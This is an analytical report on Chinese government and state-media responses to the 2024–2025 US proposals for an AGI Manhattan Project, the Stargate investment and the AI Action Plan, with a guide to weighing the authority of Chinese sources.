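# Chinese official and media reactions to US plans for an AGI project and AI dominance, 2024–2025

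## What did Washington propose, and who speaks for China?

In three announcements between November 2024 and July 2025, American officials and executives treated artificial intelligence as a field in which the United States must stay ahead of China. On 19 November 2024, a congressional commission asked Congress to fund a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI). On 21 January 2025, President Donald Trump presented Stargate, a company that planned to spend $500 billion on data centres. On 23 July 2025, the White House published an AI strategy titled "Winning the Race". The commission's proposal was advice, Stargate is a private investment that Trump endorsed, and only the strategy is government policy. Chinese commentators differ in official standing at least as much, from Foreign Ministry spokespersons to professors quoted in newspapers.

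### The Manhattan Project proposal

The proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created in October 2000 to study how trade with China affects American national security. All twelve members voted to approve the commission's annual report, *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), according to its opening letter by chairman Robin Cleveland and vice chair Reva Price. The report makes 32 recommendations "for congressional consideration" and identifies ten as the most important. In the first of those ten, the commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability".

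The original Manhattan Project was the wartime programme in which the US government and private industry built the first atomic bombs. The commissioners did not say which of its features they had in mind. Their specific requests concern money and priority, but the name also recalls a secret weapons programme that began out of fear that an enemy would build the bomb first.

Their definition of AGI is not quite consistent. They wrote that AGI systems are "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but also that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine that only equalled people would meet the first description but not the second. The first is closer to common usage, in which AGI means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all cognitive tasks.

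The commission attached two specific requests to the recommendation:

- Congress should give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the funding to go with it. Congress normally votes money year by year, so a longer contract gives a company more reason to build something that takes years to pay off.
- Congress should direct the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, suppliers must fill the government's rated orders ahead of their ordinary business. The system has two ratings, DO and DX, and a DX order goes ahead of a DO order as well. The commissioners did not list the items, though chips and servers would be the obvious candidates.

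The recommendation does not specify a funding amount, lead agency or deadline. In her Reuters story of the same day, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Anna Tong noted the lack of a specific investment strategy.

*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's full report, sets out the commissioners' reasoning. They argue that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor", above all where the first mover has an advantage. They called for a race even though they judged that the United States already led in AI models and total computing power, and led in advanced chips together with like-minded countries, while China was having "mixed success". The commissioner Jacob Helberg asserted to Reuters that China was running the same race.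 The chapter also cites Project 596, the national programme through which China built its own atomic bomb in 1964, as an early example of the state-led technology drives that the commissioners see continuing under Xi Jinping.

The commission is part of the legislative branch and can only make recommendations. Congress would have to pass a law and approve funding before any programme could exist, and the administration does not have to respond to the commission. Tong described the commission as known for hawkish proposals, and readers in Beijing would have seen the AGI proposal alongside many other measures against China. Its other recommendations in the same report include ending duty-free treatment for parcels worth less than $800, requiring prior approval of Chinese involvement in American biotechnology companies, and restricting or banning imports of advanced humanoid robots from Chinese-controlled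 firms.

### Stargate

Two months later, on his first full day back in office, Trump appeared at the White House with Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Trump (2025), in *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, introduced Stargate as a new American company that would invest "$500 billion at least" in AI infrastructure. Son, at the lectern, called that figure a goal. Reuters, in a story that the Utah broadcaster KSL ran as *Trump announces private-sector $500B investment in AI infrastructure*, wrote of "up to" $500 billion. In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), OpenAI and SoftBank wrote that the company "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. Only the $100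 billion was therefore a firm commitment, although the $500 billion figure was repeated more widely.

SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from the United Arab Emirates, put up the first equity. A fair part of the capital was Japanese and Emirati, though Trump presented the project as a declaration of confidence in America. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman. Arm, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Oracle and OpenAI as technology partners. Ellison said that ten buildings of half a million square feet each were already under construction in Abilene, Texas, and that the number would grow to twenty.

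The government's announced role in Stargate was small. Defense One (2025), an American defence news site, reported that Trump took credit for organising the project without saying what role the government might have in it, though he did promise to help "through emergency declarations" so that the companies could build their own power plants beside the data centres. He announced no federal money. Washington was already interested in data centres. A week before leaving office, President Joe Biden had signed an order to lease federal land for very large AI data centres and their power supply, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Stargate is easily confused with the Manhattan Project proposal because both involve AGI, enormous sums and a rivalry with China, but it did not come out of the commission's recommendation and needed no vote in Congress.

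Trump mentioned China twice when discussing the investment. He first said "China is a competitor, and others are competitors" while explaining that he wanted the technology to stay in the United States. Later, he listed Stargate with other investment pledges and claimed, without offering evidence, that the total was "money that normally would have gone to China or other countries", and in particular to China.

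It was the businessmen who brought up AGI. Son expected it "very, very soon", with artificial superintelligence to follow, and Altman was glad for AGI "to get built here". In their written announcement, OpenAI and SoftBank promised to "secure American leadership in AI" and to provide "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies". A few paragraphs later, they promised AGI "for the benefit of all of humanity". A foreign reader could take either passage as the true purpose.

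### The US AI Action Plan

In January 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", that required a plan for AI. The White House released the plan on 23 July. The next day its press office hailed "a new era of artificial intelligence dominance" in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). Three officials signed the plan's introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, acting as national security adviser.

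The best-known phrase in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) comes from the epigraph on its opening page, where Trump calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The epigraph is about technology in general and is not one of the plan's measures. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio used similarly strong language in their own text, writing that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and must win it as it won the space race.

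America's AI Action Plan groups its measures under three pillars. The first, "Accelerate AI Innovation", is mostly domestic and calls for fewer regulations, support for models that anyone can download, and faster adoption in business, government and the armed forces. One item, aimed directly at China, is for a Commerce Department centre to test Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The second pillar, "Build American AI Infrastructure", covers building permits, chip factories and electricity. In it, the White House conceded that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid.

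The third pillar, "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security", concerns the rest of the world most directly. The White House wants to export the whole American "technology stack", from chips and models to applications and standards, to every country willing to join what it calls America's AI alliance, so that those countries do not turn to rivals. It wants American diplomats to counter Chinese influence in international bodies that write rules and standards for AI. It also wants stricter export controls, the US rules that limit the sale of advanced chips and related technology to China. The proposals include checking where chips are, extending the rules to components of chipmaking machines, and using tariffs against allies that sell China what the US restricts.

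The plan never uses the term AGI. According to its introduction, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", and military and economic benefits will follow from that. The plan describes a race for customers and standards, with many small victories, whereas the commission had described a race to acquire one capability. A Chinese writer who rejects "dominance" may therefore be responding to the plan without holding any view on AGI, and the reverse is also possible. The plan has the most authority of the three American texts because it sets the administration's policy and assigns tasks to named agencies, though many of those tasks still needed new rules or money.

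### Weighing Chinese voices

Specialists have long graded Chinese statements by who makes them. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller 2013), a study for the US National Defense University, traced how Beijing behaved in military crises from Korea to Taiwan. Beijing used a graded scale of official protests, authoritative press comment and statements by leaders, and moved up the scale if the dispute continued. A data-centre venture is very different from a border war, so Beijing's reactions should not be expected to follow every step, but the speaker's rank is still part of the message.

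Speeches by Xi Jinping and the premier carry the most authority and set policy, as do documents of the party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet. Ministry spokespersons rank below these and state the government's position on current matters. Mao Ning, Lin Jian and Guo Jiakun were the Foreign Ministry's spokespersons in the period covered here, and spoke on foreign affairs. The Commerce Ministry's spokespersons address trade restrictions. An embassy spokesperson who answers a reporter's question also speaks for the government, but with less authority.

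China's Foreign Ministry usually comments at its regular weekday press conference, where a spokesperson answers journalists' questions. On the *Spokesperson's Remarks* page of its website, the ministry lists these briefings separately from the statements it issues on single events. A separate statement suggests that the ministry itself thought the subject worth raising, whereas an answer at a briefing shows that a journalist did.

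*Studying Chinese Foreign Policy Narratives* (Mochtak and Turcsanyi, 2021) compiled nearly 23,000 questions and answers from the ministry's briefings between 2002 and 2020. It found that journalists can generally ask what they like, but the ministry alone decides what appears in the published transcripts and may omit or change passages. It concluded that the transcripts are highly authoritative because they contain what the ministry wants the public to hear, but that they are a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately believe.

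The ministry can cut much of a briefing from its transcript. In 2012, when China expelled the Al Jazeera correspondent Melissa Chan, 14 of the 18 questions reporters asked at one briefing were about her, and the Associated Press found all 14 missing from the online transcript. If a topic doesn't appear in a transcript, perhaps no reporter asked about it, or perhaps the ministry removed the exchange. Its absence doesn't prove that Beijing had no view. A bland or evasive answer in the transcript is better evidence, because the ministry chose to publish it.

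When Mochtak and Turcsanyi collected their material, the ministry's site kept only about two years of transcripts online, so they had to recover older ones from the Internet Archive. If the site still works that way, the November 2024 briefings will disappear from it around the end of 2026.

State media, the news outlets owned by the party or the state, come next, and their authority varies. Xinhua is the state news agency, under the State Council, and People's Daily is the newspaper of the party's Central Committee. When either prints an official document or reports a leader's speech, the text carries the authority of its source. Their commentaries are harder to weigh, but the signature helps show how much authority a piece has. People's Daily uses collective pen names for important pieces. One is Guo Jiping, short for "important commentary on international affairs", according to the China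 Media Project's *China in 2020* (2020). Another is Zhong Sheng, which the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, treats as an official diplomatic voice. An article under such a name carries more authority than one by a named columnist on the same page.

Wording also helps show whether a statement reflects policy. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes how the party argues over policy in internal channels and then publishes the agreed result in fixed formulas, called *tifa*. Officials show loyalty by repeating a formula word for word. A stock phrase that goes back to a leader's speech or a party document is therefore better evidence of policy than a striking phrase that appears once.

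Wang also warned against the opposite mistake, writing that foreign analysts often overstate the authority of incomplete information, for instance by counting words in a single speech. Even an article in People's Daily, the party's own newspaper, does not necessarily state the party line. Wang cited a 1975 Central Intelligence Agency assessment which recorded that the paper had once carried two articles with flatly opposed views in the same issue.

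Global Times and China Daily rank a step lower, but foreigners quote them far more often because both publish in English. Global Times belongs to People's Daily and is known for a combative, nationalist tone. China Daily, an English-language paper under the party's propaganda department, writes largely for readers abroad. Their editorials stay within what the party permits, and some carry messages officials want foreigners to hear, but neither paper makes policy. People can also draw authority from a post they no longer hold. In *Hu Xijin calls for tolerance and freedom under China's constitution*, Hu was writing on his personal blog as a former editor-in-chief of Global Times, and what he publishes there binds neither the paper nor the party.

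A signed opinion piece is weaker evidence still, because it gives its author's view, as China Daily often notes below such pieces. The author's employer matters because "Chinese think tank" covers very different institutions. The China Institute of International Studies belongs to the Foreign Ministry, and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations to the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences answers to the State Council. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology works for the industry ministry, so its researchers are close to the people who write AI rules. University scholars are further from the government, although some advise it. Readers can infer from an affiliation whom an author probably briefs and what the author probably cannot say in print, but not that the article states a ministry's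 position.

An expert quoted in a state newspaper is also not stating government policy, even when the headline reads "China says". Chinese experts disagree in print about AI, as they do about much else, and an editor who wants a sharp quote can find someone to supply it. Experts also don't always speak freely. In testimony to a US hearing, published as FPRI's *Hearing on China's Narratives Regarding National Security Policy* (2011), a witness described how propaganda officials coordinate with the policy experts who often speak to foreign media, and advised looking closely wherever the message at home differs from the one abroad. The language of a text therefore matters as well as its author. The same scholar may publish an English column in China Daily and a Chinese article in a policy journal in the same month, and the Chinese article is usually the better guide to what Chinese specialists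 tell one another.

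## What did the Chinese government say, and when did it say nothing?

The US AI Action Plan is the only one of the three American initiatives on which a Foreign Ministry answer has been found, and that answer is two mild sentences long. Six ministry transcripts from the days after the Manhattan Project proposal and Stargate contain no question about either. In the same months, and again in 2026, the same spokespersons used much harsher language about American export controls and American accusations against Chinese AI companies. Beijing seems to respond more harshly to American restrictions than to declared American ambitions, but some cases don't fit this pattern.

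### November 2024: objections to the report, but not over AGI

The commission released its report in Washington on 19 November 2024. China's Foreign Ministry had already finished that day's briefing, as it posted the transcript at 19:08 Beijing time, shortly after six in the morning in Washington. Reporters had their first chance to ask the ministry about the Manhattan Project proposal the next day. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 20, 2024* (2024) contains seven questions, on data flows, Pakistan, Thailand, Taiwan, Brazil, Russia's nuclear doctrine and the jailed Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. None concerns the commission, and Lin did not bring it up.

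The ministry's transcripts for 22 November, with twelve questions, and 25 November, with fourteen, also contain nothing on AGI or the commission. The evidence for 21 November is thinner. Marine Link's *Danish Eyes on Chinese Vessel Following Subsea Cable Cut* (2024), a shipping news story from that day, reports Lin's remarks about a Chinese ship near two severed Baltic cables but does not show what else reporters asked him.

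For 22 November, at least, the English transcript omits no question that appears in the Chinese. The questions match one for one in *【双语】外交部例行记者会 / MFA Regular Press Conference (2024年11月22日)* (2024), a bilingual text reposted by a news site for overseas Chinese. The translators did soften some phrases. Lin said in Chinese that certain countries use international law when it suits them and discard it when it does not, but the English has only "the selective approach to international law".

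The Commerce Ministry's briefings contain nothing about AGI either. The questions in the ministry's *MOFCOM Regular Press Conference (November 21, 2024)* (2024) are about Asia-Pacific trade agreements, even though the commission had also recommended ending duty-free treatment for small parcels, which matters a good deal to Chinese online retailers. The 28 November transcript covers tariffs, electric cars, an industrial park and a rumoured round of chip restrictions.

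The Chinese embassy in Washington is the remaining possible source. Embassies often answer reporters individually, and no single archive collects the replies, so a comment could exist in a little-read article. The Reuters story by Martina and Tong (2024), *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, opens with the commission's case for the programme, and that opening includes no Chinese response. No official Chinese answer on AGI has come to light, nor has any sign that a reporter asked for one.

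Chinese officials had noticed the report. At 4:02 on the morning of 20 November in Hong Kong, mid-afternoon on 19 November in Washington, the government of the Hong Kong Special Administrative Region announced that it "strongly disapproves of and firmly rejects" the commission's findings. Its spokesman defended the city's national security laws, courts, elections, schools and press at length but did not mention AI. The Foreign Ministry's office in Hong Kong has also protested against one of the commission's annual reports, again over Hong Kong, according to The Standard's *Beijing's Hong Kong office slams US report*. Hong Kong's government does not set Chinese foreign policy and had no particular reason to discuss a national AI programme.

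The Foreign Ministry's responses to other American reports a month later suggest that it would not ignore a report merely because it came from an advisory body. On 23 December Mao Ning dismissed the annual report of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, which had accused Beijing of growing interference in Hong Kong and Macao. She said that the commission smears China for political purposes and has no credibility, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams US report which smears ‘One Country, Two Systems’* (2024). On 19 December Lin Jian had called an American report on China's armed forces "filled with bias", as quoted in Xinhua's *China refutes US irresponsible report on military, security developments* (2024).

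Neither document imposed anything on China, but both criticised its conduct. The Manhattan Project proposal asked Congress to fund an American programme, so it gave a Chinese spokesperson much less to deny.

### January 2025: a question from the Stargate event, but not about Stargate

Stargate had far more publicity, and at least one reporter in Beijing had followed the event closely. The ministry's transcript of Mao Ning's briefing on 22 January 2025, the day after the announcement, contains sixteen questions. Bloomberg asked what China made of Trump's openness to Elon Musk or Larry Ellison buying TikTok. Trump had made that remark while unveiling Stargate with Ellison at his side, according to Capital Brief's *Trump open to Musk or Larry Ellison buying TikTok*. Bloomberg's reporter did not mention Stargate's $500 billion. Mao referred to what she and her colleagues had already said about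 TikTok. Other reporters asked about Trump's tariff threat, the Panama Canal and whether China had changed the Chinese spelling of Marco Rubio's name.

The Foreign Ministry's transcripts record eleven more questions on 23 January and nine on 24 January, none of them about Stargate. At the Commerce Ministry, reporters on 23 January asked about foreign investment, electric bicycles, imports, tariffs and TikTok. The most likely reason is that a private investment in Texas is not an obvious subject for a foreign ministry, and reporters had plenty else to ask about in the first week of a new American presidency.

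A much more senior official, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, did talk about competition in AI on the day of the Stargate announcement, but he spoke hours before the White House event and was not replying to it. Ding, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership body, was at the World Economic Forum in Davos. China Daily (2025) reported that he was answering questions from Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder.

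Ding compared AI to a car on a motorway, which cannot safely accelerate without working brakes. He said that China would not "engage in excessive international competition", according to the account posted by the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai (2025). He warned that disorderly competition between countries would turn into a "gray rhino", a danger that people see coming but ignore. Ding outranks every spokesperson quoted here, so his words are better evidence of Chinese policy on AI rivalry than anything the Foreign Ministry said that week, but they do not show what Beijing thought of Stargate.

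The next day People's Daily asked Mao Ning about China's message at Davos, which gave her an opening to return to the subject. She summarised the points in Ding's speech about climate change, the Chinese economy and globalisation, which he had said was not a "zero-sum game", but left out his remarks on AI.

### July 2025: two sentences on the US AI Action Plan

*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on July 24, 2025* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) records a question from the French news agency AFP about the US AI Action Plan, which the United States had released the day before. The reporter said the plan aimed to cement American dominance in AI and keep the United States ahead of China, and cited Trump's complaint that big technology companies had enjoyed American freedom while building their factories in China.

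Guo made only two points in his answer. He first called for everyone to work together on "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all". He then said that the emphasis "should not be on confrontation and competition" but on sharing the benefits of AI and developing together.

He did not name the United States or mention the plan, including the parts that single out China, such as stricter export controls and government tests of Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. He did not repeat the word "dominance" from AFP's question or respond to the point about factories. The closest he came to criticism was the word "confrontation", and he did not say who was confronting whom.

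The ministry had used his wording before. Lin Jian's description of Xi Jinping's speech to the G20 summit in Rio on 19 November 2024 included a call for international cooperation to ensure that AI "is for good and for all". By the standard in Wang's RAND study, a phrase that goes back to Xi is good evidence of policy. It is weaker evidence of a reaction to the US AI Action Plan, because the ministry was using it eight months before the plan came out.

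The rest of the briefing helps explain Guo's restraint. The ministry had just announced that Premier Li Qiang would open the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July. When CCTV, the state broadcaster, asked what China expected from the conference, Guo gave a much fuller answer. He said the theme would be "Global Solidarity in the AI Era" and that high-level guests would attend from more than 40 countries and international organisations. The ministry had reason to avoid a dispute over AI two days before hosting them. The word "solidarity" also contrasted with Washington's "dominance" without Guo having to criticise the US directly.

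### Where the language turns sharp

Guo had been far less restrained about American AI policy six months earlier. In its last full week in office, the Biden administration issued an export rule that sorted countries into tiers and gave close allies the best access to advanced AI chips. The same night, 13 January 2025, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the rule an abuse of export controls and said that it "severely obstructs normal trade exchanges" (Global Times, 2025).

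On Tuesday the state-run China News Service raised the rule at the Foreign Ministry's regular press conference. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the United States was "abusing export controls to maliciously suppress China", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025* (2025). He said that Washington had split the world into tiers "to maintain its supremacy", and that its real purpose was to deprive developing countries, including China, of the right to make their own scientific progress. He also spoke of fears of "a new tech Cold War" and promised firm measures to protect Chinese companies.

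Guo ended that January answer with a paragraph on Chinese support for open, inclusive AI development from which all countries benefit. His July answer is more or less that paragraph cut to two sentences, without the charge that the United States was seeking supremacy. The omission is striking because Guo had to infer that aim in January, whereas by July the White House had put global dominance in writing as its goal.

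Chinese officials also used this kind of language about restrictions that were not yet in force. On 25 November 2024, six days after the commission's report appeared, Reuters asked Mao Ning about new export restrictions that the US Chamber of Commerce expected as early as the following week. She condemned "malicious attempts to block and suppress China" and promised "resolute measures". Three days later, He Yadong of the Commerce Ministry answered a similar question in similar terms. Mao, He Yadong and Guo all accused the United States of overstretching "the concept of national security", which suggests that officials draw their angry answers, like their gentle ones, from a stock of approved phrases. Whether an answer is angry or gentle is therefore more informative than its exact wording.

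In 2026 the dispute turned to distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. American officials accused Chinese companies of using it to copy the best US models. On 24 April Guo called American claims about AI laboratories' intellectual property "utterly groundless" and urged Washington to stop its "technological coercion", according to *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026) by CGTN, China's international state broadcaster.

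The Chinese government used its harshest wording in July 2026. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 on 16 July, US officials talked of investigating Chinese AI companies and perhaps imposing sanctions on them. On 27 July the Commerce Ministry published *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, in which it called the accusations and threats "a typical form of AI hegemonism". "Hegemonism" is an old Chinese term of abuse for domineering conduct by a great power.

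Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the Chinese text independently and rendered the phrase as "a classic case of hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere". In its introduction to the translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, CSET pointed out a tension between the spokesperson's flat denial that Chinese companies had distilled American models and the argument that distillation is common in both countries. The spokesperson ended by requesting more dialogue on AI between the two governments.

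No Chinese ministry is on record as using the term "AI hegemonism" in July 2025, though it would have been a natural description of a White House plan for global dominance in AI. The Commerce Ministry used the term a year later, when American officials threatened particular Chinese companies.

### Does Beijing answer restrictions harshly and ambitions mildly?

The pattern holds fairly well for technology policy. Chinese officials gave long, hostile answers to chip controls and threatened sanctions, but only two polite sentences in response to a declared goal of dominance. The comparison between January and July 2025 is especially useful because the ministry, the spokesperson and the general subject were the same.

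But two groups of answers do not fit this pattern. The December 2024 replies to American reports were sharp, although the reports restricted nothing. Guo's remarks of April 2026, which answered an accusation, were also sharp. Officials responded gently to Trump's January 2025 threat of a 10 per cent tariff, although it would have cost China a great deal. Mao Ning said on 22 January that a tariff war has no winner and that China would uphold its national interests. Two days later she recommended dialogue, as did the Commerce Ministry.

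More accurately, Chinese spokespersons respond sharply when Washington limits China's access to technology or accuses China of wrongdoing, and mildly or not at all when Washington announces what America intends to build. The evidence on American plans is thin, because there is only one answer to examine. The lack of answers about the Manhattan Project proposal and Stargate fits this pattern but could have other explanations.

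Reporters choose the questions at Foreign Ministry briefings, which probably accounts for much of the silence in November and January, since a spokesperson who isn't asked about Stargate has no need to comment on it. But the ministry can also issue its own statement, as the Commerce Ministry did within hours of the chip rule, or add to a transcript later. On 22 November 2024, it added a long answer on Taiwan to the transcript, in response to a question a reporter had raised after the briefing ended. Chinese state outlets can ask questions too. China News Service asked about the chip rule, although it was AFP that asked about the US AI Action Plan. This suggests that officials felt no urgent need to speak, but it doesn't prove that they decided to keep quiet.

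The ministry's editing of transcripts is a weaker explanation. The ministry could have cut a question about AGI or Stargate, and comparing the Chinese and English texts would not reveal a cut made in both. However, the reporter who asked could still have published the answer, and foreign agencies tend to notice when their questions disappear, as they did in 2012. Editing cannot explain why the July answer was mild, unless Guo said something harsher in the room and AFP did not report it.

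Diplomatic timing is a more persuasive explanation. In late July 2025, American and Chinese negotiators were about to hold another round of trade talks in Stockholm, and a quarrel over the plan would not have helped Beijing. The answers from January 2025 also fit this explanation. At the briefing where Mao responded mildly to Trump's tariffs, she complained openly about accusations and sanctions from "the Biden administration", which had left office two days earlier. Beijing seems to have been giving the new president a chance.

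But the ministry is not always polite before talks. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on distillation. Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI governance later that month. Mao Ning still told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and smears, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The article noted that she did not address any of the allegations against individual companies, and suggested that neither government wanted a detailed argument just before the meeting. Upcoming talks may therefore limit how much a spokesperson says about the substance of an accusation, even if they don't prevent a sharp reply.

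The wording of AFP's question in July 2025 probably mattered too. The reporter asked about dominance and factories, and Guo had a ready-made phrase about AI for all. The plan also proposed extending export controls to components of chipmaking machines. If AFP had asked about that, Guo might well have used the language Mao used in November 2024 about restrictions that the US Chamber of Commerce had only forecast.

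## How did Chinese media and experts receive the call for a Manhattan Project for AGI?

Chinese state media gave the Manhattan Project proposal little coverage. Only two newspaper articles discussing it have been found from the six weeks after the commission released its report. Both are in English, and neither considers what it would mean for China if the United States built AGI first. China Daily covered the proposal in a few paragraphs of a story that focused more on trade. Global Times ran a column by a Chinese analyst who recommended parts of the idea to other countries. Chinese writers first argued in depth about the comparison with the atomic bomb project a year later, after Trump had applied it to a different programme.

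### China Daily: more about trade than AGI

Xu and Yang (2024), in *US report on China slammed*, covered the commission's report for China Daily on 28 November. They singled out two of its 32 recommendations as an escalation: the AI programme and an end to China's permanent normal trade relations with the United States, which give Chinese goods the ordinary tariff rates that most US trading partners get. Without that status, they wrote, Chinese goods could face a baseline tariff of at least 35 per cent. They gave this threat more space than any other subject, including the AI programme.

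The article cites only one Chinese scholar, Yang Nan of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' Institute of American Studies, and cites Yang only on trade, not on AGI. Yang argued that ending the status would violate World Trade Organization rules and push up American inflation, and that the United States would struggle to replace China's market and supply chains.

For comment on the AGI proposal, they turned to Anthony Moretti, an American who teaches communication at Robert Morris University in Pennsylvania. Moretti said that Washington treats almost all Chinese technology as a threat, which leaves it "nowhere to go in terms of cooperation". He also questioned whether data collected by Chinese products is any more dangerous than data collected by other countries' products. His complaints about American suspicion of Chinese technology hardly address the commission's proposal, which asked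 Congress to fund an American technology.

Moretti had already written about the commission's report in a 24 November article for Global Times, which The Manila Times reprinted. He mocked the commissioners for travelling to Taiwan and Japan but apparently not to China. He thought only one recommendation, the loss of normal trade status, should frighten people. He did not mention AGI.

The emphasis on trade is understandable because Trump had just won an election after promising heavy tariffs on Chinese goods. Chinese exporters knew how much a 35 per cent tariff would cost them, but nobody could yet say how the AGI programme would affect China.

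### Global Times: a hostile headline over three lessons

*US Manhattan Project-style AI plan exposes its urge to maintain tech dominance* (2024), the only Chinese article devoted to the proposal, appeared on 30 December 2024 as an opinion column in the economy section of Global Times. Its author is an unnamed expert at the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), a research institute under China's industry ministry that advises on industrial policy. The column reads much more like a policy brief than its headline suggests.

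The analyst began with American news reports that Biden's executive order on AI might soon be repealed to speed up research in Silicon Valley, and predicted that AI would be a top priority for both countries over the next four years. The analyst then used the commission's proposal, known from Reuters, as an example of where American policy was heading.

According to the analyst, the programme had two main aims. One was to keep the United States technologically dominant by pooling resources and combining computer science, neuroscience and engineering. The other was economic, as AGI would make production more efficient, create new services and stimulate related industries such as cloud computing and big data. The analyst expected Washington to follow up with much more public money for AI research, perhaps through dedicated funds for basic research, applied research, industrial use and training.

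The analyst conceded that the programme's prospects "remain unclear" but still found "valuable insights" in it. The column ends with three:

- Governments should make technological innovation a strategic priority. The analyst called the American example "a call to action for other nations".
- They should plan for the long term, with the state and private companies investing together over many years.
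- They should concentrate resources on the biggest problems. In the analyst's view, the original Manhattan Project succeeded largely because it could mobilise the best scientists and engineers in the country, and even the world. A government that wants a breakthrough today therefore needs to coordinate people, materials and money.

The column ends there, without a closing attack on Washington. The analyst did not object to a race for AGI, warn that AGI could be used as a weapon or escape human control, or call the proposal zero-sum. The text lists dominance as the first of the two American aims and describes both in the same even tone. Only the headline, with the words "exposes" and "urge", makes the aim of dominance sound like an accusation.

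Newspaper editors usually write the headlines, and Global Times readers expect a combative one. That probably accounts for much of the gap, though the column doesn't show who chose the wording. The content of the advice also matters, because Chinese officials have long praised their political system for its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings, and they like to cite China's atomic bomb as proof. The commissioners had also cited the Chinese bomb programme. An analyst at a Chinese planning institute would have found it awkward to condemn Washington for borrowing a method that Beijing counts among its strengths.

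The "other nations" presumably include China, although the analyst never names it as one. If so, the column argues for more state coordination and more public money for AI in China, which is the kind of advice CCID exists to give. It does not propose a Chinese AGI project.

The analyst also overstated the proposal's status. The column describes the United States as having made AI a cornerstone of national strategy "through this initiative", but the proposal was only advice to Congress. Readers who knew of it only from Global Times could have concluded that Washington was already carrying it out.

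### Few other Chinese responses

Chinese-language responses from late 2024 are hard to find. One small check is the regular digest of foreign commentary that the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing publishes for Chinese specialists. For 21–22 November, just after the commission's report, CISS (2024) summarised twelve articles, none about the report. A week later it summarised thirteen more, and none of those was about the report either.

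The digest draws on foreign magazines and think tanks and does not normally cover congressional documents, so this is weak evidence that specialists ignored the proposal. But its editors did cover closely related subjects, including an American warning that Biden's policies would create a "military-AI complex" and a Politico article on OpenAI's plans for special AI economic zones, which reported the company's view that American-led AI must prevail over China's.

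The commission's reputation in China may also have kept interest low, since editors who don't see it as neutral have little reason to study its recommendations closely. In 2020, years before the commission said anything about AGI, China Daily accused it of presenting a one-sided picture of US-China relations. Guancha's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an article on a nationalist Shanghai news site, described the commission as hawkish and recounted its July 2026 visit to China, the first in seven years. Michael Kuiken, who led the delegation, complained that many of the meetings he had requested did not take place. Guancha also quoted Denis Simon, a long-time analyst of Chinese technology, who said that the Chinese side regards the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder.

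### What became of the proposal

The commissioners kept promoting the idea in Washington. In February 2025 Axios (2025) interviewed Kuiken and the commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, about their effort to interest lawmakers in it. In May both men spoke at a think tank event that The Washington Times (2025) covered. Kuiken estimated that the programme would need $10 billion to $30 billion over several years. He dismissed the worry that it would start something like a nuclear arms race, saying that in AI "there basically is one going on right now". Schriver expected private companies to lead the technical work but saw a role for the federal government, which he said would have to change how it buys technology.

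By then, the private companies behind Stargate had promised to begin deploying $100 billion immediately, more than three times Kuiken's upper estimate.

No law creating or funding the programme has come to light. Congress may have adopted a smaller part of the idea in one of its long annual defence bills, so lawmakers did not necessarily reject it. The commission moved on to other priorities. Its first recommendation in November 2025 was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

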